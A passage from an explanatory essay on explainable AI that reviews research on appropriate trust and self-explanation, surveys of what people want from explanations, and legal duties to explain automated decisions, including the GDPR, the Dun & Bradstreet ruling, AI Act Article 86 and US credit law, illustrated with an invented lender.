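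A single trust score may not show whether this has happened. If the officer rates her trust at 4 out of 7 for both groups of applicants, a useful explanation might move her to 6 for salaried applicants and 2 for seasonal workers. Her average would still be 4, so a study that asked only about trust in general would find no effect. A sales brochure that raised both ratings to 6 would look like a success in the same study, although half of the added trust would be unjustified.

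To fill in the table's columns, the bank also needs records of how often the model was right about each kind of applicant. Even a completely faithful explanation of one refusal doesn't contain that information.

Mueller and colleagues think that anyone who works with such a system holds a mixture of all four attitudes, and that the mixture keeps changing. They add that reliance can drop sharply when a system fails in a way that no human would.

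### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

People try to work out for themselves how a system behaves, whatever it shows them. Mueller and colleagues call this self-explanation and think developers should support it instead of "spoon feeding" users finished explanations. Their Self-Explanation Scorecard, which Gary Klein and others in the group devised in 2019, uses eight levels to rank what a system can offer to help users explain it to themselves.

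The table applies it to the invented lender and the refused applicant, with his income of 4 and one missed payment.

| Level | What the system offers | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | "Refuse" |
| 2. Features | The inputs that mattered | Income and missed payments, highlighted on the form |
| 3. Successes | Cases the system got right | A past applicant with an income of 6 and no missed payments, whom the model approved and who repaid |
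| 4. Mechanisms | A general account of how it works | A note that the model rewards income, penalises missed payments and compares the total with a threshold |
| 5. AI reasoning | The steps behind its decisions | The calculation 8 − 3 = 5, which is below 10 |
| 6. Failures | Cases the system got wrong | A past applicant with an income of 7 and no missed payments, whom the model approved and who defaulted |
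| 7. Comparisons | Similar or altered cases side by side | This applicant next to one with an income of 6.5 and one missed payment, whom the model approves |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | The reasons for its mistakes | A note that the borrower who defaulted was a seasonal worker who had applied in his best month |

Levels 6 and 8 are the most useful for justified mistrust. At level 5 the officer can check the arithmetic but may not know that the model misjudges seasonal workers. At level 6 she knows that it makes mistakes, and at level 8 she knows which applications to examine more closely. A bank that stopped at level 3 would show her only successes, which could easily make her trust the model too much.

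Mueller and colleagues say that a higher level is not always better, though they suppose that higher levels generally give users more relevant information. They report that the Scorecard helped developers see the strengths and weaknesses of their own systems. They cite no experiment comparing the eight levels, so the order is best taken as the judgement of experienced researchers.

### The design principles

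The 2021 paper ends with 14 principles, many of which overlap. A large group concerns the user's situation. Developers should involve users from the beginning, consider their goals and expertise, and offer an explanation when something surprises them, since people often don't need one otherwise. Developers should also expect to explain a system again after it changes.

Other principles concern what to show. Mueller and colleagues recommend combining global explanations, which describe how a system works in general, with local ones, which give the reasons for a particular decision. They also recommend contrasts and carefully chosen examples, because random examples may not help at all. They don't think transparency is enough, since a user may be able to see how an algorithm works and still not understand it.

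One principle with consequences well beyond design is that explaining is a process in which explainer and explainee reach common ground, the psychology of language's term for the knowledge and assumptions people share in a conversation. Suppose the officer's screen shows "income: −2". She takes this to mean that the applicant earns too little to repay the loan. The designer meant only that he earns 1 less than the average applicant, which lowers his score by 2 points. A colleague would probably notice the misunderstanding from her next remark and correct it, but a fixed screen can't. In Mueller and colleagues' sense, the screen has not explained anything to her, though it may explain the score well to the engineer.

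This is partly a decision about how to use the word "explanation", and no experiment can show that it is correct. But it suggests that officers who can ask questions and try out changes to an application should understand the model better than those who see a fixed screen, and researchers can test this.

Another principle is that explanations have many different consequences, so developers should decide which ones they want and measure those. This is sensible advice for a bank that wants its officers to make better decisions, but a vendor who wants officers to like the product could equally follow it by adjusting the explanation until satisfaction rises. To rule this out, Mueller and colleagues rely on their separate demand that trust be justified.

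Under the same principle, they warn that people may come to trust a system simply because they have received more information about it, whether or not they understand it any better. They connect this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's finding that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. An officer who has read ten pages about a credit model may feel that she knows it. According to the 2019 review, asking people to explain a system in their own words can expose gaps in their understanding. A bank could also ask the officer to predict the model's decision on a few new applications before letting her use it.

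However, the illusion concerns people's confidence in their own understanding, which is different from trust in a machine, so it makes the warning plausible but is not a test of it.

### The assumed path from explanation to better decisions

Behind the principles is a causal claim, which Mueller and colleagues state in two sentences and for which they cite no study at that point:

explanation → understanding → appropriate trust and reliance → better joint performance

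Each arrow is a hypothesis that could fail in an ordinary bank. The officer may misunderstand an explanation. She may understand that the model misjudges seasonal workers but follow it anyway, because overruling it means extra paperwork. Or she may rightly reject its advice on a seasonal worker and then make a worse decision of her own.

The group has not always put the steps in the same order. In the framework that the 2019 review presents for DARPA's programme, explanations lead to better mental models and better performance, which in turn produce appropriate trust. The order matters to anyone who wants to improve decisions by first getting trust right, because if trust comes last, it may result from working well with a system and do little to help people work well with it.

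The studies in the 2019 review give mixed support to the arrows. Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave some users of a music recommender detailed explanations of how it worked. These users soon had sound mental models of it, while users without the explanations still lacked them after five days. This supports the arrow from explanation to understanding. But the group with the explanations was no better at correcting the recommender's choices. Those whose mental models improved most did correct it more efficiently. Understanding may have helped them, or quick learners may be good at both understanding the recommender and correcting it.

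Understanding why a system errs can lead people to trust it too much. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that people who knew why a decision aid might err trusted and relied on it more, "even when the trust was unwarranted". Knowing the reason for an error apparently made it easier to excuse. An officer who learns that the model misjudges seasonal workers could likewise assume, without checking, that it is otherwise sound.

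Later design advice has often made the same assumption. Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) say in *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* that explanations can help people form appropriate trust. They cite, for example, a finding that people who trust an explanation are more likely to trust the system behind it, but this is evidence of more trust, not necessarily of appropriate trust. They illustrate their advice with a task in which an AI agent helps people estimate the calories in a meal, but report no results from it.

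### Alam's simulated diagnoses

Mueller and colleagues repeatedly cite a 2020 master's thesis by Lamia Alam, another member of the group. By their account, it found that explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, that local explanations improved immediate satisfaction, and that global ones affected users' final judgements of how well they understood the system. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) describes two experiments with results consistent with these findings.

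In one study, 80 undergraduates played patients with stomach trouble who consulted a simulated system called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the symptoms. When the patient did not improve, it ordered more tests and correctly changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. One group received no explanations. Another began with a tutorial on how MediBot makes diagnoses, which included a success and an initial failure. A third group saw a chart each week of how likely each disease was, along with the reasons for MediBot's decision.

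The weekly explanations helped most around the change of diagnosis, when they typically prevented a drop in satisfaction. The result for trust was weaker, since the explanations' effect on it did not vary significantly from week to week. The tutorial warned students about this kind of mistake, but their weekly ratings were no better than those of students who received no explanation.

At the end, both groups with explanations agreed more strongly than the others that MediBot worked by systematic elimination and that they understood why it had changed its mind. Alam and Mueller write that the tutorial produced better ratings than the weekly explanations on two statements about understanding, but their pairwise comparisons show no significant difference between the two groups. The 2021 paper therefore draws too sharp a contrast between local and global explanations. The local ones improved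 satisfaction, and they raised rated understanding about as much as the global ones did.

The tutorial reached level 6 on the Scorecard because it contained a general mechanism, a success and a failure. The weekly charts and reasons correspond roughly to level 5, yet the tutorial did less for satisfaction than they did, which is a good reason to take the caution about the Scorecard's ranking seriously.

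The other experiment, with 113 students, compared written reasons alone, reasons with charts, reasons with examples of earlier patients, and no explanation. While MediBot was revising its diagnosis, students who saw charts or examples trusted it more than those who got no explanation. Written reasons alone made no significant difference. Once MediBot had reached the correct diagnosis, all four groups were about equally satisfied.

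These results support the advice about timing, at least for patients' feelings, but provide little evidence about the assumed path to better decisions. The students rated their own understanding but were not tested on it. They had no advice to accept or reject, so the experiments could not measure reliance or performance. In the experiment with the tutorial, rated understanding rose but trust did not. This result doesn't support that path, but it doesn't refute it either, because appropriate trust need not be higher trust.

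It is also unclear whether the added trust was justified. MediBot's first diagnosis was wrong, though it was the best the evidence allowed, so a patient who kept trusting it was arguably being reasonable. But every student used the same competent system, so to learn whether explanations promote justified trust, the researchers would have needed a second MediBot that made poor diagnoses and explained them just as well.

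### Experiments and experience

Mueller and colleagues call their principles "empirically-grounded". This is truer of some than of others.

The advice to encourage self-explanation has the best experimental support, mostly from research on learning. In a 1987 experiment by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, participants had to find out which factory was polluting a river by choosing which pollutants to test for, and a computer recommended tests. Among participants who reasoned aloud, those who received explanations for the recommendations did better than those who did not. The study involved no AI in the modern sense, and the explanations were reliable because humans had written them.

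Some of the evidence for learning through experience comes from SHERLOCK, a tutor for technicians who repair electronic circuits. After about 25 hours with it, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed colleagues with ten years or more. Sherrie Gott, who ran the test, credited the realistic problems and the chance to learn by doing. But an officer judging a credit model's advice faces a different task from a technician repairing circuits.

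The principles on studying the workplace, building whole explanatory systems and explaining repeatedly rest mainly on the history of expert systems and the experience of Mueller and colleagues. Their 2021 paper does not compare systems that follow the principles with systems that don't. The principles may still be right, and advice such as involving users early would be sensible even without an experiment. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that following the principles guarantees nothing, and that strong conclusions require tests with the intended users in their actual work.

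Most of the studies of explainable systems in the 2019 review had fewer than 100 participants, and those with college students typically had about 20. Few measured mental models directly. None included a control group that received clearly deficient explanations, so it is unclear whether people trust a system more because of an explanation's content or simply because they were given one.

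## Interviews, surveys and literature reviews on why explanations are wanted

Miller, like Mueller and colleagues, based his view of what explanation is for mostly on theory and earlier research. Other researchers have asked professionals and members of the public what they want from explanations, or have collected the aims that appear in published papers.

These studies record what people say they want, which might not help them if they got it. The early survey in which respondents ranked explanation first among the abilities of a medical system shows that the demand is old, but it has the same limit.

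### Aims that researchers attribute to people

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, used a term search to find more than 100 peer-reviewed papers that present explainable AI as indispensable for giving people something they want. From these papers they listed nearly 30 wishes, including trust, fairness, privacy, safety, debugging and scientific insight. They matched the wishes to five groups of people and discussed two examples for each group.

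| Group | At the invented bank | Wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Users | The loan officer | A usable system; trust that fits what the system can do |
| Developers | The engineer | Checking that the system works as intended; better performance |
| Affected parties | The applicant | Fairness; ethical treatment |
| Deployers | The managers who chose the system | Acceptance by staff; compliance with the law |
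| Regulators | The financial regulator | Trustworthy systems; accountability |

Only the engineer's wishes are clearly technical aims.

Some of the wishes conflict. According to Langer and colleagues, the worst outcome for managers is that staff reject a system that works properly and leave it unused. But the loan officer needs her trust to match the system's reliability. An explanation that made her accept every recommendation would give the managers the acceptance they want and leave her with unjustified trust.

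Langer and colleagues use "accountability" to mean being able to identify who is to blame for a mistake. They worry that an opaque system makes this harder. If the officer has no way of knowing that a recommendation is wrong, blaming her alone ignores the system's part in the error. An explanation might help trace the error to its source, but accountability also needs someone who can enforce it.

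The main weakness of the list is that researchers wrote it. Langer and colleagues say that most of the papers only claim that explanations can fulfil a wish, and few test this. Where a paper didn't say who had the wish, they assigned it to a group themselves, mostly by common sense. The table therefore shows what researchers believe loan officers and applicants want. Langer and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies of how much these wishes matter to the people concerned. They also suspect that some researchers use one word for different wishes, or different words for the same wish, so the list may be too short or too long.

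They add that it may not be right to grant every wish for an explanation. A job applicant may want to know why she scored badly on a selection test, but if the explanation shows candidates how to beat the test, the employer can no longer use the test. The bank has a similar problem if applicants learn the scoring formula and overstate their incomes.

### Understanding as the route to everything else

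Langer and colleagues also propose a model of how explanations fulfil wishes. A method produces information about the system, the information helps a person understand the system, and this understanding helps to fulfil the wish. Context affects the last two steps. For example, an officer with ten minutes per application may learn a lot from a chart that a colleague with one minute ignores.

They distinguish between, for example, a system being fair and a person being able to tell whether it is fair. For any wish on the list, an explanation can help a person tell whether the system fulfills it, but only sometimes helps to fulfill it. If an explanation shows the regulator that the lender's model considers only one month's income and therefore misjudges seasonal workers, the model will still misjudge them until someone changes it. For other wishes, understanding the system directly helps to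 fulfill the wish. If the officer wants to keep her independence from the system, understanding a recommendation helps her make up her own mind.

Mueller and colleagues also assume that explanations work by improving understanding, but the results they expect are appropriate trust and better joint performance. Langer and colleagues make the broader claim that understanding is crucial for fulfilling wishes in general. This is doubtful for some of the wishes on their own list. Managers who want staff to accept a system could achieve that with an explanation that is merely convincing, as Miller suggested, or by ordering staff to use it. The claim is more plausible for appropriate trust, though an officer could also develop that from the system's record of successes and failures, without understanding how the model works.

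### Trust and persuasion in published definitions

Researchers' definitions also indicate what they think explanations are for. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 papers that tested explanations with real users and counted the main words in their definitions. In definitions of explainable AI, "understand" occurs 15 times, "transparency" 8 times and "trust" 4 times. In definitions of "explanation" and "explainability", "understand" is also the most common word for a purpose, and "trust" is not a listed keyword. Accountability is not a listed keyword for any of the three terms, although one of the quoted definitions mentions it.

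Zhang and colleagues write that researchers commonly define explainability through transparency, trust and comprehensibility. In their counts, trust appears much less often than understanding. This fits Miller's view that learning is the primary function of explanation, but only loosely, because a paper can define explanation in terms of understanding and still justify the research by the need for trust. Zhang and colleagues do something similar when they present explainability as a way to support user trust and responsible decisions.

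A few of the definitions explicitly include persuasion. According to one, the provider of information usually starts an explanation to clarify or justify a recommendation and "convince the recipient to comply with it". According to another, one thing a useful explanation might do is persuade users to accept a system's suggestions. The review's search terms favoured search engines and recommender systems, where the company behind the system often has something to sell, so such definitions may be rarer in research on medicine or lending.

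The review also counted 126 measurements of explanation quality. Researchers measured usefulness 14 times, accuracy or fidelity 14 times, and trust in the explanation itself only 4 times. Zhang and colleagues mostly left out the effects of explanations, including any effect on trust in the system, so the low number doesn't mean that researchers neglect trust.

### Methods built for the people who build AI

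Many explanation methods seem to suit engineers best, whatever aims researchers state. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) argues that most methods reflect the point of view of computer and data scientists, and that researchers rarely consider what consumers prefer. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) quotes a similar view, that much of the research follows the needs of the people who build AI and not necessarily those of the people who use it. The review found few papers on how needs differ between groups of people, fewer than on how users differ in their knowledge of AI. Langer and colleagues say that much of the field produced new methods without checking whether they were useful to anyone, except perhaps developers.

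This is a good reason not to take the stated aims at face value. A paper may list trust and fairness as aims in its introduction and then present a tool that only an engineer can use. But these observations are about research, and they don't show what companies do with the results. A bank might give loan officers explanations from a method designed for engineers, or it might use the method only to find faults in the model before anyone else sees it.

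### Interviews with professionals

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They included former members of the military, government scientists and independent consultants. The interviews averaged 23 minutes and covered how others had explained AI systems to them, what more they wanted to know and when more knowledge would have helped.

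Hoffman and colleagues report that only about half of the participants always wanted explanations or needed better ones. The interviewers had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got. Elsewhere, Hoffman and colleagues report that only three participants explicitly wanted to know how the AI works, and that one denied needing explanations at all. These figures are hard to reconcile, partly because some participants wanted to understand a system but didn't care for the explanations that came with it.

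Thirteen of the 18 participants spoke more often about what other people needed to understand than about their own need for explanations. This matters for surveys of demand because a manager who says that "users need explanations" is guessing about someone else. Four participants made the opposite guess about some other group, denying that it needed its own kind of explanation.

Those who did want to understand a system often had to explain it to somebody else. One participant described giving a commander results and having to admit to not knowing how the system had produced them. This participant disliked using anything they couldn't explain, and would either check a tool's answer against their own analysis or not use the tool. The loan officer who has to give an applicant reasons is in much the same position, because an explanation is useful to either of them only if they can pass it on.

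Many participants were more curious about the data than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know what data the developers had trained it on, whether those data were biased and whether they resembled the current situation. With this information, a loan officer could have guessed that a model trained mostly on salaried borrowers would do badly with seasonal workers, which she could not have learned from the importance weights for a single applicant.

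Participants also wanted access to people. One learned most by sitting next to a developer and asking "dumb questions", and got a better account of a complicated topic from a stranger on YouTube than from anyone else. Several judged a system partly by its vendor, and an explanation of a model's output can't establish whether the vendor is honest about the model's limits. One participant complained that contractors "promise us the world" and that some of their tools ended up doing very little.

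Participants liked to "poke around" in a system by changing an input and watching what happened. This is roughly what one would expect from Miller's research on contrast, although participants cared less about why the system chose one option over another than about how it handled bad data and unusual cases. This preference also supports the advice of Mueller and colleagues to help users explain a system to themselves. But the same group conducted the interviews after it had argued for self-explanation, so independent interviewers might have drawn a different lesson from the same remarks.

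All but one of the participants mentioned trust, but the consent form weakens this evidence because it had already stated that people cannot see inside AI systems and "develop trust in them by understanding how they work". Still, two participants described trust that came from something other than an explanation. One never fully understood a system but had worked with it long enough to trust it. Another was willing to start from trust when the task was simple, but not when lives were at stake.

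Hoffman and colleagues say their findings broadly match Langer and colleagues' list, though debugging and informed consent did not come up. One participant did say that users who understand a networking system find it easier to troubleshoot, which is close to debugging. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a focus group by Sam Hepenstal and David McNeish, in which 12 developers and users discussed their needs. The group raised both non-technical aims (appropriate trust and responsibility) and technical ones (understanding the data, the system's limits and ways to verify it).

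The groups also overlapped in the interviews. Most participants had worked in more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes wanted the same thing explained in the same way. Some end users wanted the technical detail that designers tend to reserve for engineers. For example, a bank that gave every officer a simplified explanation could frustrate one who used to write software.

The sample limits how widely these findings apply. The researchers recruited the 18 participants through their own professional contacts. Sixteen were men, and all 18 had postgraduate degrees. None took part as someone an AI system had refused a loan or a job.

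### What people bring to an explanation

A person's background may also change what they take from an explanation. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports hints of this from a case study, where people with technical knowledge of computing differed noticeably from others in their confidence and in how understandable they found the explanations. The paper treats this as an open question and suggests giving engineers and lay passengers of self-driving cars the same explanation and comparing their reactions. Zhang and colleagues mention a later study that found such differences between people with different AI backgrounds.

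If background matters this much, an average over all participants can hide opposite reactions. An engineer may see a weight of −3 and wonder how the method calculated it, while a layperson may be impressed simply because the explanation includes a number. Many studies could not detect such a difference. Of the 121 user studies in Zhang and colleagues' review, only 34 reported how much participants knew about AI.

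Users' expectations also seem to affect whether an explanation is appropriate. *Understanding Consumer Preferences* describes an experiment in which people saw how an AI system had classified texts. When the output matched their expectations, an explanation of why the system had produced it seemed appropriate. When the output didn't match, neither this kind of explanation nor a counterfactual one seemed appropriate. This is a problem for designers, because people mostly ask for explanations when they are surprised. The surprised users may have wanted to know why their expectation was wrong, or they may have wanted a different output, in which case no explanation could have satisfied them.

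### What members of the public want

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops with people who might be subject to decisions made with AI. Researchers from Google and the market research firm Ipsos held five three-hour workshops in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in late 2019, each with 12 people of varied age, income and education. After an hour's introduction to AI, the participants discussed hypothetical systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and law enforcement. For each case they chose among three systems, some more accurate and others easier to explain, appeal against or oversee.

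Participants thought explanations could help people find errors and challenge a decision, learn what to do differently next time, and expose discrimination. Some thought an explanation showed respect or created goodwill, and a few hoped that doctors would learn something from a diagnostic system's reasons. Woodruff and colleagues also list building trust and satisfaction among the purposes people discussed.

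Several of these purposes concern what people can do after a decision. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. Someone with a low credit score wanted to know how to raise it. One participant asked how to improve their situation "so the computer will smile upon me", a question that a counterfactual explanation answers directly.

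Participants also described situations where they would not need an explanation. They might not understand it, it might come at a bad moment, or the reason might be obvious, as with a photograph of a car running a red light. Some were satisfied if someone had verified the system's accuracy. One German participant saw no need to know how a system works if it is right in 19 cases out of 20, but others feared that their case would be the one it got wrong.

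One American participant's answers illustrate how much people's stated wishes depend on what they are asked. The participant said they had trouble with deep learning because they were the type who needs to know how a result came about. But they also chose the most accurate system without explanations, reasoning that they would not understand some explanations anyway and could still appeal and discuss the score with someone. Both statements may be sincere, but a survey that asked only whether people want explanations would have recorded only the first.

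The design probably encouraged participants to think in terms of a choice between accuracy and explanation, because the researchers presented the two as a trade-off and sometimes exaggerated it to start a discussion. Most participants found the scenarios remote from their daily lives. Woodruff and colleagues do not report the votes, and their list of purposes shows the range of people's reasons but not how common each one is.

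No explanation could provide much of what participants wanted. They expected AI to apply rigid criteria and to miss what they called soft factors, such as whether a job applicant would fit into a team or how much pain a patient with a bad hip is in. Woodruff and colleagues introduce the term "negotiability" for the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. One German participant noted that a rejected applicant can now try three institutions that may each use different criteria, but if they all adopted the same AI system, even a thousand applications would all be refused.

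For the refused loan applicant, negotiability might mean telling someone at the bank that he starts a better-paid job next month. He can learn from an explanation that his income is too low, but he also needs a person who will listen and has the authority to change the decision.

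## Laws, court rulings and arguments about accountability

The person with the authority to change a bank's decision may work in a court or a regulator's office. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which one party (the actor, here the bank) has to explain and justify its conduct to another (the forum, here the court or regulator). The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

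When a regulator examines a bank's refusals, the bank is the actor and the regulator is the forum. Courts, parliaments, auditors and journalists can also be forums. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries can't formally punish anyone, but they can be very effective at getting people redress. Bovens acknowledges a dispute about whether accountability requires consequences, but he includes them because an actor who risks nothing is only volunteering information.

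Under this definition, a bank that publishes its scoring formula is transparent but not yet accountable, because no specific person or body has to examine it. Accountability also concerns what the actor has already done, so consulting customers before choosing a model doesn't count.

Bovens wants the actor to explain and justify its own conduct. An account of how a model scored one applicant covers only a small part of a bank's conduct. The bank also chose the model, the data and the threshold for approval, and a regulator may want reasons for each choice. An explanation method can't supply those reasons, because the model doesn't contain them.

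### When the law makes people explain themselves

People don't have to explain every decision they make. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017), written for a Harvard group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, examines when society, and US law in particular, demands explanations from people. It identifies three typical conditions: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it, someone could make use of knowing that it was wrong, and there is some reason to suspect that it was.

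Suspicion of error can come from what the decision-maker considered or ignored, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon or a lender never looks at an applicant's credit report. It can come from the result, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers. It can also come from the situation, such as one in which company directors may be tempted to enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense. The conditions for demanding an explanation are matters of degree, so a serious injury can justify the demand even when the evidence of error is fairly thin.

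Explanations also take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so hospitals expect these explanations from new doctors but not from experienced ones.

The law requires explanations in some situations but not others. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence so that the defendant can challenge them, but nobody can make a jury explain why it believed a witness. One argument for protecting juries is that jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer popular verdicts to correct ones. If a badly designed product injures someone, the manufacturer is liable whatever its reasons for the design, so its explanation is legally irrelevant. In most discrimination cases, the person complaining must produce some evidence of intentional bias before the other side has to explain itself. In jury selection, employment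 and housing, however, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes a group can be enough.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz found more agreement about what an explanation should contain. It should answer at least one of these questions:

1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
3. Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

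They argue that anyone with access to an AI system can generally answer such questions by varying its inputs and watching the output. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can change only the applicant's race and run the system again. The investigator doesn't need to see the model's inner workings, so this method also eases worries about trade secrets.

They also require what they call counterfactual faithfulness. If a lender tells someone that it refused her a loan because of her income, and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect to get the loan. To make this measurable, they treat the explanation as a simple rule that makes its own predictions. The rule is faithful to the system in a particular case if both give the same output for that case and still agree when the inputs change slightly. A regulator could then require a system to be explainable in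 a certain proportion of cases, or only in certain kinds of case.

The race test doesn't work when a system never receives an applicant's race, because there is no race input to change. The system may still infer race from other data, such as shopping patterns. Doshi-Velez and Kortz conclude that developers must be allowed to collect sensitive data to check for such stand-ins, and that the law must stop companies from using the data for anything else.

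Timing is another difficulty. A doctor can usually give her reasons years later if a patient sues, but an AI system can be explained afterwards only if its designers arranged for it to keep the relevant records. Even then, the parties to a lawsuit may raise a factor that nobody thought to record. But a system's records can be exact, unlike people's notoriously inaccurate accounts of why they did something. Doshi-Velez and Kortz recommend that for the present the law should demand explanations from AI systems wherever it would demand them from a person, so that decision-makers can't use the technology to avoid accountability.

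### What the GDPR requires

Existing laws already impose some duties of this kind. Three of them matter most to someone whom a lender has refused.

| Law | Who owes the explanation | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | The organisation that controls the personal data | The person the data are about | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision |
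| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses a high-risk AI system | A person whom its decision adversely affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The applicant | Specific reasons for the refusal |

Such texts are good evidence of which aims lawmakers impose, but they can't show whether applicants understand the explanations they receive or challenge refusals more successfully as a result.

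Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. If an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

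Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions explanations, but Article 22 doesn't. Recitals are part of the regulation's introduction and help courts interpret the articles, but they aren't binding by themselves. This left unclear how much of an explanation the GDPR guaranteed, and Doshi-Velez and Kortz thought in 2017 that it required one only in very limited contexts.

The word "solely" also makes it unclear whether Article 22 covers decisions that people and systems reach together. A bank could argue that the article doesn't apply because a loan officer makes the final decision. This argument is presumably stronger if she considers each application herself than if she just approves what the system recommends.

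### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The Court of Justice of the European Union gave a much firmer answer about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score. The company provided nothing further, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, considered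 the duty fulfilled. CK then went to court to have the decision enforced.

The Vienna court that heard CK's case found clear signs that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her was false. The company had told her that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had judged her unable to pay €10 a month. A court-appointed expert said that CK needed the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

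The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right in such cases is to let people express their view and contest the decision, and they need to understand the reasons to do so. The explanation must therefore be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. But a company can't refuse to give an explanation because its system is complex.

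The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and usable. Because the explanation must cover the procedure "actually applied", the company can't give a plausible account of one it didn't use. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from what CK had been told, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference to her, even though it was the phone company that had refused her.

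The two requirements can conflict, as the Court's own suggestion about counterfactual explanations shows. It said the Vienna court could accept telling CK how far different data would have changed the result as sufficiently transparent and intelligible. CK could easily use such an explanation, but she may learn little from it about the procedure the company applied, because it can be true of many different procedures. The ruling leaves national courts to decide how much more she needs.

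It also gives CK limited means of checking what she is told. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it noted that her right to check her own data comes from a different part of Article 15. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access if it would compromise a business secret.

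The arrangement fits Bovens's idea of accountability well, because an applicant who can't verify an explanation has a forum that can demand the underlying material. But the process can be slow. CK had a final, enforceable decision in her favour from 2019, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice sent the dispute back to Vienna for a ruling on how to enforce that decision.

The GDPR may change. PubAffairs Bruxelles reported in *AI Act* in May 2026 that the European Parliament was working on a proposal to amend data protection law.

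### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's right to an explanation is better suited to shared decisions. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The text omits the word "solely", so a loan officer's signature on a refusal doesn't by itself exempt the bank. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

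The bank must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This mostly requires usable reasons for the decision as a whole. The bank might comply by saying that the system recommended refusal, an officer reviewed the recommendation, and low income and a missed payment were decisive. The article doesn't explicitly require the bank to explain how the model combined those two factors.

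Even so, the system's role could be hard to describe accurately. An officer who agrees with nearly every recommendation may sincerely say that she used the system only for guidance, and the bank may have no record that shows otherwise.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, says the explanation should give people a foundation for exercising their rights. It also lists exceptions, including systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure and cases where other EU law provides otherwise. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right and the article covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, expects more of it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026)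 says explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. That is a reasonable aim, but the article doesn't include it in what an organisation owes.

The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the older text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the stand-alone high-risk systems in Annex III, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among them. It is less certain that the delay covers Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter from the requirements for high-risk systems. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so applicants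 may be unable to rely on it before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The American duty is much older and isn't specific to AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant that they are available on request. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

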